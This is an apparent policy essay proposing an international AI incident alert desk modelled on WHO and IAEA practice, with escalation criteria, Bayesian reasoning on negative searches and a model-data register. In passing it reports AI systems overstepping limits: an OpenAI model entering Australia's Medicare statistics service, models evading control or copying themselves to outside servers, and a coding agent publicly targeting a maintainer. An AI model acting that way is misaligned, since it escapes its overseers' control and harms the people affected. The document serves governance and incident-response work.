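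A scan of the day's news would probably also have missed the OpenAI model's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service. For most AI emergencies, direct alerts from developers, governments and employees are likely to matter far more than scanning.

Open sources also attract people who want to deceive. Anyone can now generate 50 differently worded posts about a stolen model in a few minutes, and software that groups near-identical items would count them as separate reports. Analysts would have to try to trace each post to someone who saw something first-hand, and count all 50 as one report if they lead back to the same anonymous account.

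### Which government to ask, and how long to wait

The duty of states to reply to WHO could work for AI, with some changes. A health ministry can usually order tests in its own hospitals. A government asked about a stolen model may have no legal right to see the developer's logs, and would then forward the question to the company. A 24-hour duty on states would therefore achieve little unless domestic law also let governments demand an answer from developers.

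The desk would often have to ask several governments at once, as with the *Hondius*. A company in one country may train a model in a second, and the model may copy itself to servers in a third. Asking several governments helps because the country that hosts the servers has less reason than the developer's own government to play the event down. Article 9's duty to report infected travellers from abroad suggests a similar duty for AI. A country that finds a foreign model running on its servers without permission, or being used to attack its hospitals, would have to tell the desk within hours.

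Twenty-four hours is also too long to wait when someone can copy a file in an afternoon. An AI agreement could require an acknowledgement within an hour and a first answer within perhaps six, even if the answer is only "we are still looking". If no answer came in time, the desk could share the report with other contact points, clearly marked as unconfirmed. That would be stronger than Article 10, where sharing depends on a state refusing an offer of help.

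Governments could reasonably object that a rival might plant a rumour about a country's leading AI company, forcing its government either to reveal sensitive details or to let the rumour spread under an international body's name. The desk could reduce this risk by starting the clock only when a report has some independent support, such as a second source or a working link to the files, though some planted stories would still get through. But if the desk needs a government's permission to warn anyone, that government can block the warning by staying silent, and COVID-19 is a good reason not to allow that.

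An AI agreement should not copy Article 9's rule on confidentiality. Under that rule, WHO must make the information it receives available to states, and may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". When an employee reports on a developer, the employee's identity should normally be kept confidential.

### When no test settles the matter

Few AI emergencies can be confirmed or ruled out as clearly as a suspected case of Ebola. With the right test, a laboratory can usually tell whether a patient has the disease, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same sample.

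A report of stolen weights is the easiest to confirm, if someone finds a copy. The developer can calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, for both the suspect file and its own. If the codes match, the files are identical. But a thief can change the checksum by altering a single number in the file, and experts would then have to compare the two models in more detail. If nobody has found a copy, the only evidence may be a log entry showing that a large amount of data left the developer's network.

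Loss of control is harder to verify. Investigators can confirm that a model is running on a particular server by inspecting that server, but they can never fully confirm that the last copy is gone, because they can't inspect every computer in the world.

A negative finding needs the same caution as the first Ebola tests in Ituri. Suppose the desk thinks it 50% likely that intruders have taken a model's weights, and the developer searches its logs and finds nothing. The desk's reassurance should depend on *s*, the chance that the search would have found a real theft. If *p* is the probability of a theft before the search, the probability afterwards is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

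If the search would catch 60% of real thefts, finding nothing lowers the probability of a theft from 50% to 29%, still far above the 5% threshold for acting in the earlier example. To reach 5%, the search would have to catch 95% of real thefts. A test for the wrong virus has an *s* close to zero, so a negative result should barely change anyone's mind. The same is true when a developer searches its main servers but the intruders copied the weights from a contractor's backup.

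When a developer replies that it has found nothing, the duty officer should ask which systems it searched, how far back the logs go, and whether an intruder could have deleted them. If the answers are poor, the desk can keep the report open, as WHO does with an undiagnosed disease, and ask for a wider search.

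## Ranking alerts by severity with criteria agreed in advance

WHO's *Risk Assessment Manual* (2012) warns that a real outbreak is not always an emergency, since some confirmed events have little or no effect on anyone's health. The same is true of AI events, so once the alert desk has reason to believe a report, it still has to judge how severe the event is, often before verification is complete.

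Specialists can write down in advance which facts would make the theft of an AI model severe and what the duty desk should do in each case. An officer who receives an alert at 3 a.m. then only has to find those facts and look up the response. The officer can't work out at that hour what someone could do with the stolen model, so that judgement falls to the specialists, who are better qualified and have more time.

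Governments also find it easier to agree on a threshold before they know whose company is in trouble. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disputes over where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it can block joint action. Agreeing on criteria in advance settles where the threshold lies, but governments can still disagree about whether a particular event has crossed it.

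### The IAEA's event types

The IAEA's communication manual sorts events into eleven types. Four are classes of emergency at nuclear facilities. The others cover events such as a missing radioactive source or a satellite falling to Earth with radioactive material on board.

The four facility classes depend on where people need to act, and AI emergencies could be classified in a similar way. The right-hand column is only an illustration.

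| IAEA class | Where people need to act | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | At the facility, to assess the problem and limit it | The developer investigates odd behaviour in a test |
| Facility emergency | At the facility and elsewhere on the site | The developer shuts down some of its own systems |
| Site area emergency | On the site and close to it | Cloud companies and contractors must act too |
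| General emergency | On the site and well beyond it | Other governments must act |

Operators can choose a class quickly because they decide in advance which instrument readings and equipment failures belong to each one. If a reactor loses its cooling, the staff can declare an emergency without first estimating how many people might fall ill.

The IAEA has a better-known scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The manual excludes it from emergency response. INES is meant to tell the public how serious an event was, and a sound rating depends on facts that are only known later. Japan ordered the first evacuations around the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the evening of 11 March 2011, hours after the tsunami. It provisionally rated the accident at level 4 the next day, level 5 on 18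 March and level 7 on 12 April, so waiting for the right rating would have delayed the evacuations by a month.

An AI desk will face pressure to publish a single number of this kind because journalists and ministers like such numbers. It could publish one later, but on the first night of an emergency it needs severity classes linked to the actions people should take.

### Four questions for national health officials

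Health officials use a one-page flowchart, Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, to decide whether to notify WHO of an event. In the 2005 version, a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype goes straight to notification. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
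- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* requires a country to notify WHO of an event if it answers "yes" to at least two of the instrument's questions. Officials must always apply the questions to certain diseases, including cholera and Ebola, and to events of unknown cause that could be of international concern. If fewer than two answers are "yes", the country doesn't notify WHO "at this stage" but must reassess when it learns more.

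Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials in different countries would reach the same decisions. They invited the national focal points of 193 countries to judge ten invented events, and 142 completed the survey between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them supported it. The experts found five events notifiable and four not, but could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

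The officials were good at recognizing notifiable events but poor at dismissing the others. For the five notifiable events, a median of 82% of countries agreed with the experts. For the other four, the median was 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. The typical country recognized four of the five notifiable events and correctly dismissed two of the four others.

Officials tended to agree when common sense was enough to settle the question. Hardly any of them doubted that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. But they split over a moderate rise in dengue cases, because the annex doesn't say how large a rise must be to count as serious. Five of the ten closest splits were on the question about international spread.

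Officials in 64% of countries also broke the two-answer rule at least once, and this made their decisions better on the whole. If every country had strictly applied the rule to its own answers to the four questions, the typical country would have correctly dismissed only one of the four minor events, and it would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones. The experts followed the rule every time it applied, so the main problem was probably how officials answered the questions. The questions were vaguely worded, and officials' common sense partly made up for this.

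Officials tended to agree with the experts more if they used the annex more often or came from richer countries, although these two factors explained only 15% of the variation. About 70% had used it less than once a month, or not at all, in the previous year. National officials would probably use AI criteria even less often, so they would need regular practice on invented cases.

Officials may do better in real life than in the survey, where they had only a short description of each event and couldn't phone a hospital for more. They may also do worse, because the survey's outbreaks were invented, and notifying WHO of a real one can drive away tourists. The officials in the survey were, if anything, too ready to notify, but Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information.

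### How WHO ranks an event after verifying it

WHO makes an initial risk assessment of every event it verifies. It assesses events in more depth if they could overwhelm the affected country, have international implications or need WHO's operational help, using a standard method described on its *Rapid risk assessment* page. Staff rate the risk separately at national, regional and global level, so they can rate an outbreak as a grave danger to one country but a small one to the world. The result helps the Director-General decide whether to convene an Emergency Committee, the group of experts that advises on declaring an international emergency.

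These assessments are rapid only by public health standards. The page lists 20 regional and global assessments dated between 23 May 2025 and 17 June 2026, and at least 11 of them updated an earlier version. WHO issued the second version of its Bundibugyo outbreak assessment on 26 May, eleven days after laboratory confirmation, and the third two weeks later. An AI desk should also expect its first rating to be wrong and number its versions from the start.

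National officials can get a faster answer with WHO's *Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* (2026). An official answers several groups of questions to reach a risk class and a rating of confidence in the assessment. Each class comes with a set of immediate actions. According to WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm*, the tool is for signals and events that someone has already verified. The manual is 58 pages long, so officials should read it before an outbreak.

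WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026) is a longer exercise, mainly for potentially serious events for which no existing procedure sets out a response. An AI desk could divide its work the same way, with the duty officer looking up familiar cases and calling in specialists for the rest.

WHO also grades emergencies to decide how much of its own staff and money to commit, and aims to do so within 48 hours. Grades range from 1, for a limited response, to 3, for the largest. The grade reflects how much help WHO must supply, so a severe outbreak in a well-equipped country can receive a low grade. A desk that confused severity with the amount of help needed might treat a dangerous theft as minor because the developer's government had offered to handle it.

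### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Governments have not agreed on any such criteria for AI. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the longer companion to their stress-testing paper. They drew on European and Californian law and on practice in fields such as health, finance and aviation, and reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight.

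Their flowchart has three outcomes. "Escalate" mobilizes an international response, and "discard" ends the matter. In between is a notice that offers information or support to other countries. The paper calls this an "alert", but "notice" is clearer here because an alert desk uses the other word for every message it receives. The officer takes the questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? The officer also records high, medium or low confidence. A doubtful case stays open while someone looks for better evidence.
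2. Is the AI system in scope? The proposal excludes no field, not even military uses.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, and a model evading its developer's control. Any of them means escalating at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
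4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If several incidents share a cause, such as the same model, behaviour or attacker, the officer assesses their combined harm.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognized category, and how severe is it? The officer escalates if it reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a scale from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
6. Do countries need to work together to contain the incident or respond to its spread? If so, the officer escalates.
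7. Will permanent damage affect other countries, even if the incident itself is no longer spreading? If so, the officer escalates.
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other AI systems may share? If so, the officer sends a notice. If not, the officer discards the case.

Like the IAEA's classes, the question about immediate dangers depends on what has gone wrong, not on how many people have suffered. The harm scale has the same weakness as INES, because the officer may not know how much harm was done until days later. The three immediate dangers therefore matter far more than the scale in the first hours of an emergency.

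Permanent damage is also difficult to judge on the first night. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and repairing the effects on society. Each stage has a number *D*, from 0 if people can undo everything to 1 if they can undo nothing. If the developer has lost control for good, *D* is 1 for regaining control and for both later stages. The officer uses the highest value of *D* that fits the first report and lowers it as better evidence arrives.

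The argument for starting with a high rating comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that uncertainty makes it more valuable to avoid steps nobody can undo. The desk can later lower a rating that was too high, but if the rating starts too low, the chance to contain a copied file may be gone by the time anyone corrects it.

Taken literally, though, this would put nearly every report of a runaway model at the top of the scale, because a first report will rarely rule out that the developer has lost control permanently. The method would begin to distinguish between cases only after the developer had supplied some facts.

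### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then tried the criteria on ten documented cases and varied the details to see when the result changed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; mass production of sexualized images of real people with Grok; signs of severe mental distress among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign using AI-written fake news; a Russian-linked network's attempt to fill AI training data with propaganda |
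| Notice (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Two of the discarded cases do not fit the flowchart well. The targeting case tested the exclusion of military uses, but the longer paper excludes nothing, so an officer following the flowchart would have gone on to the next question. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, but an officer hearing of it on the first night should have kept it open as a doubtful case because the possible harm was a chemical or biological attack.

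We also learn little from the test about the emergencies that most need an alert desk, because none of the ten cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights or a model its developer could no longer control. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Haustein's survey would be worth repeating for AI, with officials from many countries judging the same invented incidents. This would cost little, and governments could do it before agreeing to set up a desk.

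The exercise was more useful for finding flaws in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues identified four:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see that someone has stolen its model but have no way to see what the thief does with it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Many small cases of manipulation can add up to serious harm without any one of them crossing a threshold.
- **Using legal terms as thresholds.** Part of the EU's definition of a serious incident concerns infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. An officer can't test that in an hour.
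- **Looking only for separate events.** OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That problem has no starting date, so a rule that waits for an incident will miss it.

For the last flaw, they suggest measuring the normal rate of a problem and reporting any rise above a set limit. This method needs continuous data that developers don't yet publish, and it suits a regulator better than an alert desk that must act within hours. The two flaws an alert desk most needs to avoid are waiting for confirmed harm and relying on legal terms.

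### Working through the Medicare case

The OpenAI model's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service is a good test case for the eight criteria. Suppose a desk using them had received an alert about it at the time.

The officer could easily answer the opening questions, because an AI system was clearly a cause and nothing is out of scope. If none of the three immediate dangers applied, the officer would look for a pattern. To find one, the officer would need to know whether other developers' models had done something similar, but the desk would know only about the cases people had reported to it.

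The harm would fall under privacy and would probably be well short of "severe", because OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nothing would still be spreading if the company had stopped the exercise, and there would be little permanent damage if the model had copied no data. The officer would then reach the near-miss question and send a notice, since other developers run similar exercises and might have the same weakness.

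But the officer might not get that far. One of the immediate dangers is a model evading its developer's control, and this model was somewhere it had no permission to be. An officer who read "control" broadly would escalate straight away. The European code of practice defines loss of control more narrowly, as cases where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The case would not meet that definition as long as OpenAI could still switch the model off.

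So two careful officers could follow the same flowchart, and one could mobilize an international response while the other issued a routine notice. A definition agreed in advance would remove most of that difference. The officer would then need to know only whether OpenAI could stop the model at the time, and would have to get that information from OpenAI.

### Missing facts and events that fit no class

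Criteria reduce how much judgement a desk needs, but it still needs just as much information. Gomez and colleagues found that, for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger before harm occurs, and they have the least reason to report it. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that criteria are usable only if it is clear who has which data at each point in an incident.

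Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. The Russian influence campaigns in the test left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them, so a desk that questioned only AI companies would have missed them.

An event may also match nothing on the list. Chatham House argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends preparing tools for particular situations. Choosing those situations is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, which was central to COVID-19.

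In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within fifteen minutes. Experts still disagree about the cause. If AI agents from a dozen companies disrupted an electricity market in the same way, none of the three immediate dangers would apply. Nobody would have stolen a model, and each developer could truthfully report that its own agent was under control.

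An AI desk could reduce this problem by copying two features of the older systems. First, the IAEA classifies facility emergencies by where people must act, which works even when nobody understands the cause. The officer in the electricity case could see that grid operators in several countries needed to act that day, which would be enough to choose a class. Second, Annex 2 requires assessment of events of unknown cause. Without a similar rule, an officer who finds no matching entry may conclude that there is no emergency.

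### Escalating by default

The desk needs a default for alerts that lack a key fact or fit no class. The case for escalating them is that the worst AI emergencies are the hardest to reverse, and that the people whose information could lower the rating are often the ones withholding it. This default gives developers a reason to answer the desk's questions, because those that don't answer get the higher rating. It might also lead developers to report less in the first place, so it works best where the law already requires them to report.

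The drawback is false alarms. The typical country in Haustein's survey caught four in five notifiable events and wrongly passed on half of the others. If the officers were equally accurate and 100 alerts included ten real emergencies, they would escalate eight real emergencies and 45 false ones. Escalating by default would increase both numbers.

WHO can tolerate a ratio like that because notifications go only to WHO, whose staff assess the event before deciding how widely to warn other countries. If an AI desk mobilized every government by default, it would have no such filter, and Gomez and colleagues accept that needless escalations could damage confidence in the whole process.

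Whether the desk should escalate unclear alerts by default depends on what escalation involves. Suppose that 40 alerts a year lack a key fact or fit no class, and that two of them are real emergencies. Escalating all 40 catches both but also produces 38 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if ignoring a real emergency does more than 19 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. This is easily true if escalation means a midnight call to specialists at three national institutes, but may not be if it means sending every government a warning that names a company.

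The desk should therefore escalate unclear cases by one step, to people who can judge them, and set a deadline for those people to raise the rating, lower it or explain why they still can't decide. They should lower it only on evidence, and a developer's silence doesn't count as evidence. Six hours might be reasonable for a suspected theft of weights, but the deadline would have to be much shorter for a model that is still copying itself.

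## Assessing an emergency as it unfolds: the IAEA's experience

Once a secretariat has ranked an alert, governments want to know what is happening, whether the country in trouble is protecting people properly, and what may come next. The IAEA answers these questions for nuclear accidents and calls the work assessment and prognosis. It was given full responsibility for this work only after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, during which it could tell governments little beyond what Japan told it.

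### What the IAEA could say about Fukushima

The IAEA's emergency centre was in touch with Japanese regulators within hours of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, but it was much slower to inform the public. An explosion hit one of the reactor buildings the next day, and the agency posted a statement on its website about six hours later, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog under fire over role in Japan crisis* (2011). The Director General, Yukiya Amano, did not speak to the press until 14 March. The website kept crashing under the traffic, so officials posted notices on Facebook.

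The agency's legal role explains some of this. Ten days into the crisis, Amano defended the agency in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* (2011). He said the conventions required it to ensure the exchange of "authenticated and verified official information" and to coordinate help when a country asked for it. The IAEA uses "verified" in its narrow sense here, so the information could still be incomplete or wrong. Amano added that the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog", because each country applies safety measures voluntarily.

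The information the IAEA did publish was hard to use. *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls*, an April 2011 article by Brumfiel, described briefings full of temperatures, pressures and radiation readings with little context. When radioactive iodine reached worrying levels in Tokyo's tap water, WHO said there was "no immediate health risk" to adults, while the IAEA repeated the Japanese government's statements.

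Other governments made their own, conflicting judgements. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens within 80 kilometres of the plant to leave, while Japan's evacuation zone extended only 20 kilometres. People in Fukushima city, about 60 kilometres away, had good reason to wonder which government was right. The American advice was based on a forecast of how the accident might get worse. The IAEA had no mandate to make such forecasts at the time, as Elena Buglova, then head of its emergency centre, told a meeting in 2016, according to the IAEA's account.

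The agency could still compare measurements with its own standards. On 30 March it announced that readings in Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres from the plant, exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, and it advised Japan to look carefully at the situation. Japan designated the village for evacuation on 22 April. The agency could give this useful, specific warning without a forecast, using only a measurement and a threshold that specialists had set years before.

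### How much more critics wanted

Few critics thought the IAEA should run the response. Olli Heinonen of Harvard told Brumfiel that the agency should give its own assessment based on all the available information and seek whatever was missing. The United States and Canada also suggested in a joint statement that the agency needed to do more, according to a BET news report.

Andreas Persbo, an arms control specialist, pointed out that people fighting a meltdown won't stop to fill in a form for the IAEA. Persbo proposed having automated systems send it plant data, if governments would allow it. Duncan Snidal of Oxford explained that governments might refuse because the IAEA also investigates them for secret weapons programmes, which makes them reluctant to give it more authority. Countries threatened by an outbreak, by contrast, are eager for WHO's opinion. An AI secretariat that also policed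 an arms agreement could face the same reluctance as the IAEA.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment called proposals to let the IAEA take control in an emergency "insane". Acton said that countries might stop feeling responsible for safety and that outsiders would know the plant less well than its operators. Jeffrey Lewis, another arms control specialist, thought a more outspoken agency could have cleared up some of the confusion between Japanese reassurances and American worst-case scenarios, but that an incompetent one would have made everything "much, much worse".

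Lewis's warning is the most important one for an AI secretariat. A wrong opinion from an international body can do more damage than one from another government, because people expect the international body to settle the argument.

### A new task from governments

In its report on the June 2011 ministerial conference, the IAEA (2011) described its role in an accident as "largely limited" to distributing information that the country concerned had validated. Amano proposed at the conference that the agency also provide analysis, with scenarios of how a crisis might develop and how much radiation might follow. Ministers broadly supported this.

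They were less willing to accept outside checks on their own plants. According to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011), the IAEA appeared by late August to have weakened its safety proposals as it sought a compromise between countries that wanted binding rules and those that wanted safety to remain a national matter. The draft merely encouraged countries with nuclear plants to host international reviews.

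The emergency task remained, and the IAEA's General Conference endorsed it in September 2011. Two years later the conference made clear that the task covered all nuclear and radiological emergencies, including those involving a single radioactive source. Governments probably accepted it more easily because it required little of them. They gave the secretariat a duty to analyse emergencies but no right to demand data from governments.

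### From incoming data to a published assessment

The IAEA's *Assessment and Prognosis in Response to a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, which reports on a 2015 meeting of more than 200 experts, defines "assessment" and "prognosis" narrowly. An assessment is a judgement on whether the affected state's protective actions, such as evacuations, broadly comply with IAEA safety standards. A prognosis is a "bounding estimate" of how the emergency may progress, meaning how bad it could reasonably get. This is easier to work out than the most likely outcome.

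The process runs as follows:

1. The IAEA team reviews data from the affected state on conditions inside the plant and radiation outside it. If something is unclear or missing, the team asks the state's contact point.
2. The team compares the state's protective actions with the safety standards for that situation.
3. If it needs help, it sends the data to countries that have volunteered specialists through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), and they share their own assessments.
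4. The IAEA shows the result to the affected state, discusses any differences and seeks its agreement.
5. With that agreement, the IAEA releases the conclusions.

IAEA staff can quickly compare a government's actions with the standards because the standards, like the agency's emergency classes, tie actions to plant conditions. IAEA guidance from 2013 recommends an inner zone of 3 to 5 kilometres around a large reactor, where people should take protective action before any release if the fuel is in danger. If the government has told nobody there to move, staff in Vienna can see the problem without a weather forecast.

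Many of the experts had brought sophisticated computer models of how radiation spreads, but they broadly agreed that these were more useful for planning than in the first hours. A model needs the amount and mix of radioactive material released, known as the "source term". Early in an accident, this may be little more than a guess. When specialists compared several models of radiation dose, much of the difference in results came from the assumptions users had entered. An AI desk that asks three institutes to forecast what a runaway AI model will do should expect their forecasts to differ for a similar reason.

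RANET is a register where, before an emergency, governments list the help they can offer, which here means teams able to carry out advanced assessments. In the terms used earlier for alert desks, the IAEA has moved from being mostly a relay to being a modest assessor, and it becomes a broker when a case is too hard for its own staff. It still relays the affected state's data to other countries that want to do their own analysis, so the state does not have to answer the same question from each of them.

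### What the software does

By 2016 the IAEA had built four software tools for assessing reactors, protective actions, radioactive sources and radiation doses. According to *Technical Communication During Nuclear and Radiological Emergencies* (2019), the tools lead the user through a series of questions and arrange the answers into standard reports, which staff can send to colleagues or other organizations. A second analyst can then see how the first reached a conclusion.

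The Reactor Assessment Tool examines the condition of a reactor's safety systems and estimates whether radioactive material has escaped and how serious the release is. A version released in June 2020 added a forecasting module, according to the IAEA's 2021 article *Assessment and Prognosis*. The IAEA had by then been responsible for forecasting for almost nine years, although staff could already make forecasts by other means.

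In August 2021 the agency also launched a Database of Source Terms, where governments can store accident scenarios they have already calculated. During an emergency, an analyst could search it for the scenario most like the real event. Contributions are voluntary, and weeks after the launch the IAEA's next step was still to ask governments for entries.

These tools can't make up for poor information. The reactor tool relies on what the affected country's authorities send, so if they report that a pump is running when it has failed, the tool will show the reactor in better condition than it is.

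The IAEA (2020) published a 52-page manual for the process. The manual is still a main reference, according to *Workshop on Assessment and Prognosis During a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, the IAEA's information sheet for a November 2026 course. The course had room for 20 people and introduced them to the tools, which are open to all member states.

### Static and dynamic data

The experts at the 2015 meeting divided the information an assessor needs into static and dynamic data. Static data describe the plant's design, such as the reactor type, the fuel's composition, and the volume of the containment building and the pressure it can withstand. A government can provide these years before an accident. Dynamic data describe whether operators can currently control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and keep radioactive material inside, and how much of that material has escaped.

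Each kind of information is of limited use alone. A pressure reading from inside a containment building means little to someone who doesn't know what pressure the building can take. With that figure on file, an analyst can see how close the building is to its limit. With a second reading an hour later, the analyst can estimate when the building might reach it.

By 2015, four years after Fukushima, the IAEA's database for static data was still incomplete and did not yet contain the data, even though reactor designs change slowly and information about them can be collected without hurry. Agency staff were trying to fill the database from the IAEA's own records and regional sources, to reduce the work for governments.

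With dynamic data, the danger is instead that the IAEA asks for too much. In the 18 months before the meeting, the IAEA had practised the process with member states in seven exercises, and the experts stressed that large technical requests could strain communication channels. Earlier experience had also shown that important facts, such as whether a reactor still has cooling, can get lost among many less important ones. The experts recommended deciding in advance on the minimum set of facts needed for a meaningful assessment.

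### Who is best placed, and who has to agree

The experts accepted that the affected country's own authorities are "best placed" to make a detailed assessment and prognosis. Those authorities can speak directly to the plant's engineers and know which pumps were already giving trouble. But they don't have to share their forecast with other countries, and in the middle of an accident they may be unable to. The IAEA's forecast is meant to fill that gap in broad terms without replacing the national one.

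The harder limit is that the IAEA's 2019 communication manual requires the affected state's consent before the agency shares the results of an assessment. There are good reasons for this. The state can correct mistakes, and residents are less likely to hear one evacuation distance from their government and another from the agency. The agency also needs the state to keep answering its questions.

Under the 2015 report, if the two sides can't reach a common understanding within a "reasonable time", the Director General decides, "as appropriate", on the next steps. The report doesn't define a reasonable time or list those steps. On a plain reading, the Director General could keep negotiating, brief other governments in confidence or publish over the state's objection. Each option has drawbacks, and a Director General who depends on the state for the next set of readings has a strong reason to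 keep negotiating.

A consent rule also changes what neighbours can infer from silence. Take 100 hypothetical emergencies in which the state's response is adequate 80 times and inadequate 20 times. Assume that the secretariat always judges correctly but is late with one assessment in five, and that states block half of the critical assessments that are ready on time. By the deadline, neighbours would have heard nothing in 28 cases, 20 because the assessment was late and 8 because the state blocked it. The response would be inadequate in 12 of those 28, or 43%. A neighbour who has heard nothing by the deadline should therefore think an inadequate response more than twice as likely as the original 20%.

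An AI secretariat would do better to fix the time limit in advance. The affected state could have, say, two hours to correct errors and add comments, after which the secretariat would send its assessment to other governments with any disagreement marked. This keeps most of the benefit of consultation and removes the veto. Governments with leading AI companies would probably resist it, but they may accept it more easily if the assessment goes only to other governments' contact points and not to the press.

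### A stolen source in Mexico

The IAEA had an early chance to use its new role in December 2013, when thieves near Mexico City stole a truck carrying a cobalt-60 source. A hospital in Tijuana had used the source, which is intensely radioactive, to treat cancer. Searchers found the source two days later, outside its shielding. Such a source can kill a person who handles it, but it endangers few people at a distance.

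The IAEA joined the Mexican authorities in stating that the public "is safe and will remain safe". It also judged that the response followed its guidance for this type of event. A Mexican expert told the 2015 meeting that this improved press coverage. The matching statements reduced uncertainty among people who might have distrusted either the agency or the government alone.

This was a fairly easy case. The object was a familiar type, its dangers were well understood, and the secretariat and the government agreed. The case is good evidence that an outside opinion can support an honest government, but it does not show what happens when the secretariat thinks the government is wrong. The danger also ended once the Mexican authorities had secured the source, whereas recovering a stolen model's weights would not end the danger.

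### Observers at Zaporizhzhia

The consent rule barely fits the situation the IAEA faced at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized the plant on 4 March 2022, while Ukrainian staff kept operating it. The plant belonged to Ukraine but was under Russian control, and each government accused the other of endangering it. If the IAEA had based its assessment on official messages, it would have had to choose between the two governments' accounts.

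In September 2022 Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, led a mission across the front line and left a small team at the plant. The IAEA then kept experts there in rotation. They could report when the site lost outside power, what damage they had seen and whether they had heard explosions, without relying on either government's word.

A dispute in 2023 shows the value and limits of on-site observation. In early July, Ukraine accused Russia of placing explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings. The IAEA asked for access to the roofs, but its experts did not get onto those of units 3 and 4 until 3 August, when they found no mines or explosives. Their observation was far better evidence than a Russian denial, but it came a month after the accusation and could not establish what had been on the roofs in July.

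The team has also been careful about assigning blame. When drones hit the plant in April 2024, team members inspected the damage and confirmed the attack, including a strike on the dome of unit 6, but the IAEA did not name the attacker. An AI desk's staff stationed at a developer could likewise confirm that a model had reached outside servers and leave the question of who was responsible for later.

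But stationing observers there takes time. The first IAEA team arrived almost six months after the plant changed hands. Observers help when an emergency lasts for months or years, or begins after they arrive. If a model were copying itself across rented servers, nobody would have time to negotiate a visit.

### What an AI desk could keep on file

Developers and governments could record many useful facts about AI in a register before anything goes wrong. No such register exists, and the entries below are only illustrations.

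| Subject | Lodged beforehand | Sent during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, file size, checksums, hardware needed to run it, results of tests for dangerous abilities | Which version is involved, how much data has left, where copies are running |
| Safeguards | What monitoring exists, what the model can do if someone removes its safeguards, who can shut it down and how | Which safeguards still work, whether the shutdown succeeded |
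| Data centres | Location, operator, number and type of chips, fastest outward connection, night-time telephone number | Which machines are affected, whether the operator has isolated them |

With a few of these facts, a duty officer could estimate the minimum time left before a theft in progress is complete. If the weights fill *S* gigabytes, *x* gigabytes have already left and the connection can carry at most *B* gigabytes a second, the thieves need at least (*S* − *x*)/*B* more seconds. For a file of 2,000 gigabytes, with 500 gone and a connection of 0.125 gigabytes a second, that is 12,000 seconds, or three hours and twenty minutes.

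The estimate depends on choosing the right *S*. Engineers can often compress a model to about a quarter of its size, with little loss in performance, by storing each number less precisely. If the intruders did this before sending the model, the 500 gigabytes that have left could be all of it, and the correct bounding estimate would be that the theft may already be complete. An officer who knew only the original file size would tell governments that they had three hours left when they might have none.

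Information about AI systems would also go out of date much faster than information about reactors. A containment building keeps its volume for forty years, but a developer may replace its leading model within months and change its safeguards in a week. A voluntary register would probably be worse than the IAEA's unfilled database, because its entries would look complete while describing models that had since been replaced. Developers would have to date their entries and update them before each major release.

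A full register would also be a target for theft, because it would list where companies store their model weights and how they guard them. The desk could hold the less sensitive facts, such as file sizes and telephone numbers, and leave the rest with a national institute that can open the file when an emergency begins. This would add a call to the institute during an emergency, but it would reduce the risk of a leak that could itself cause one.

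### The missing standards

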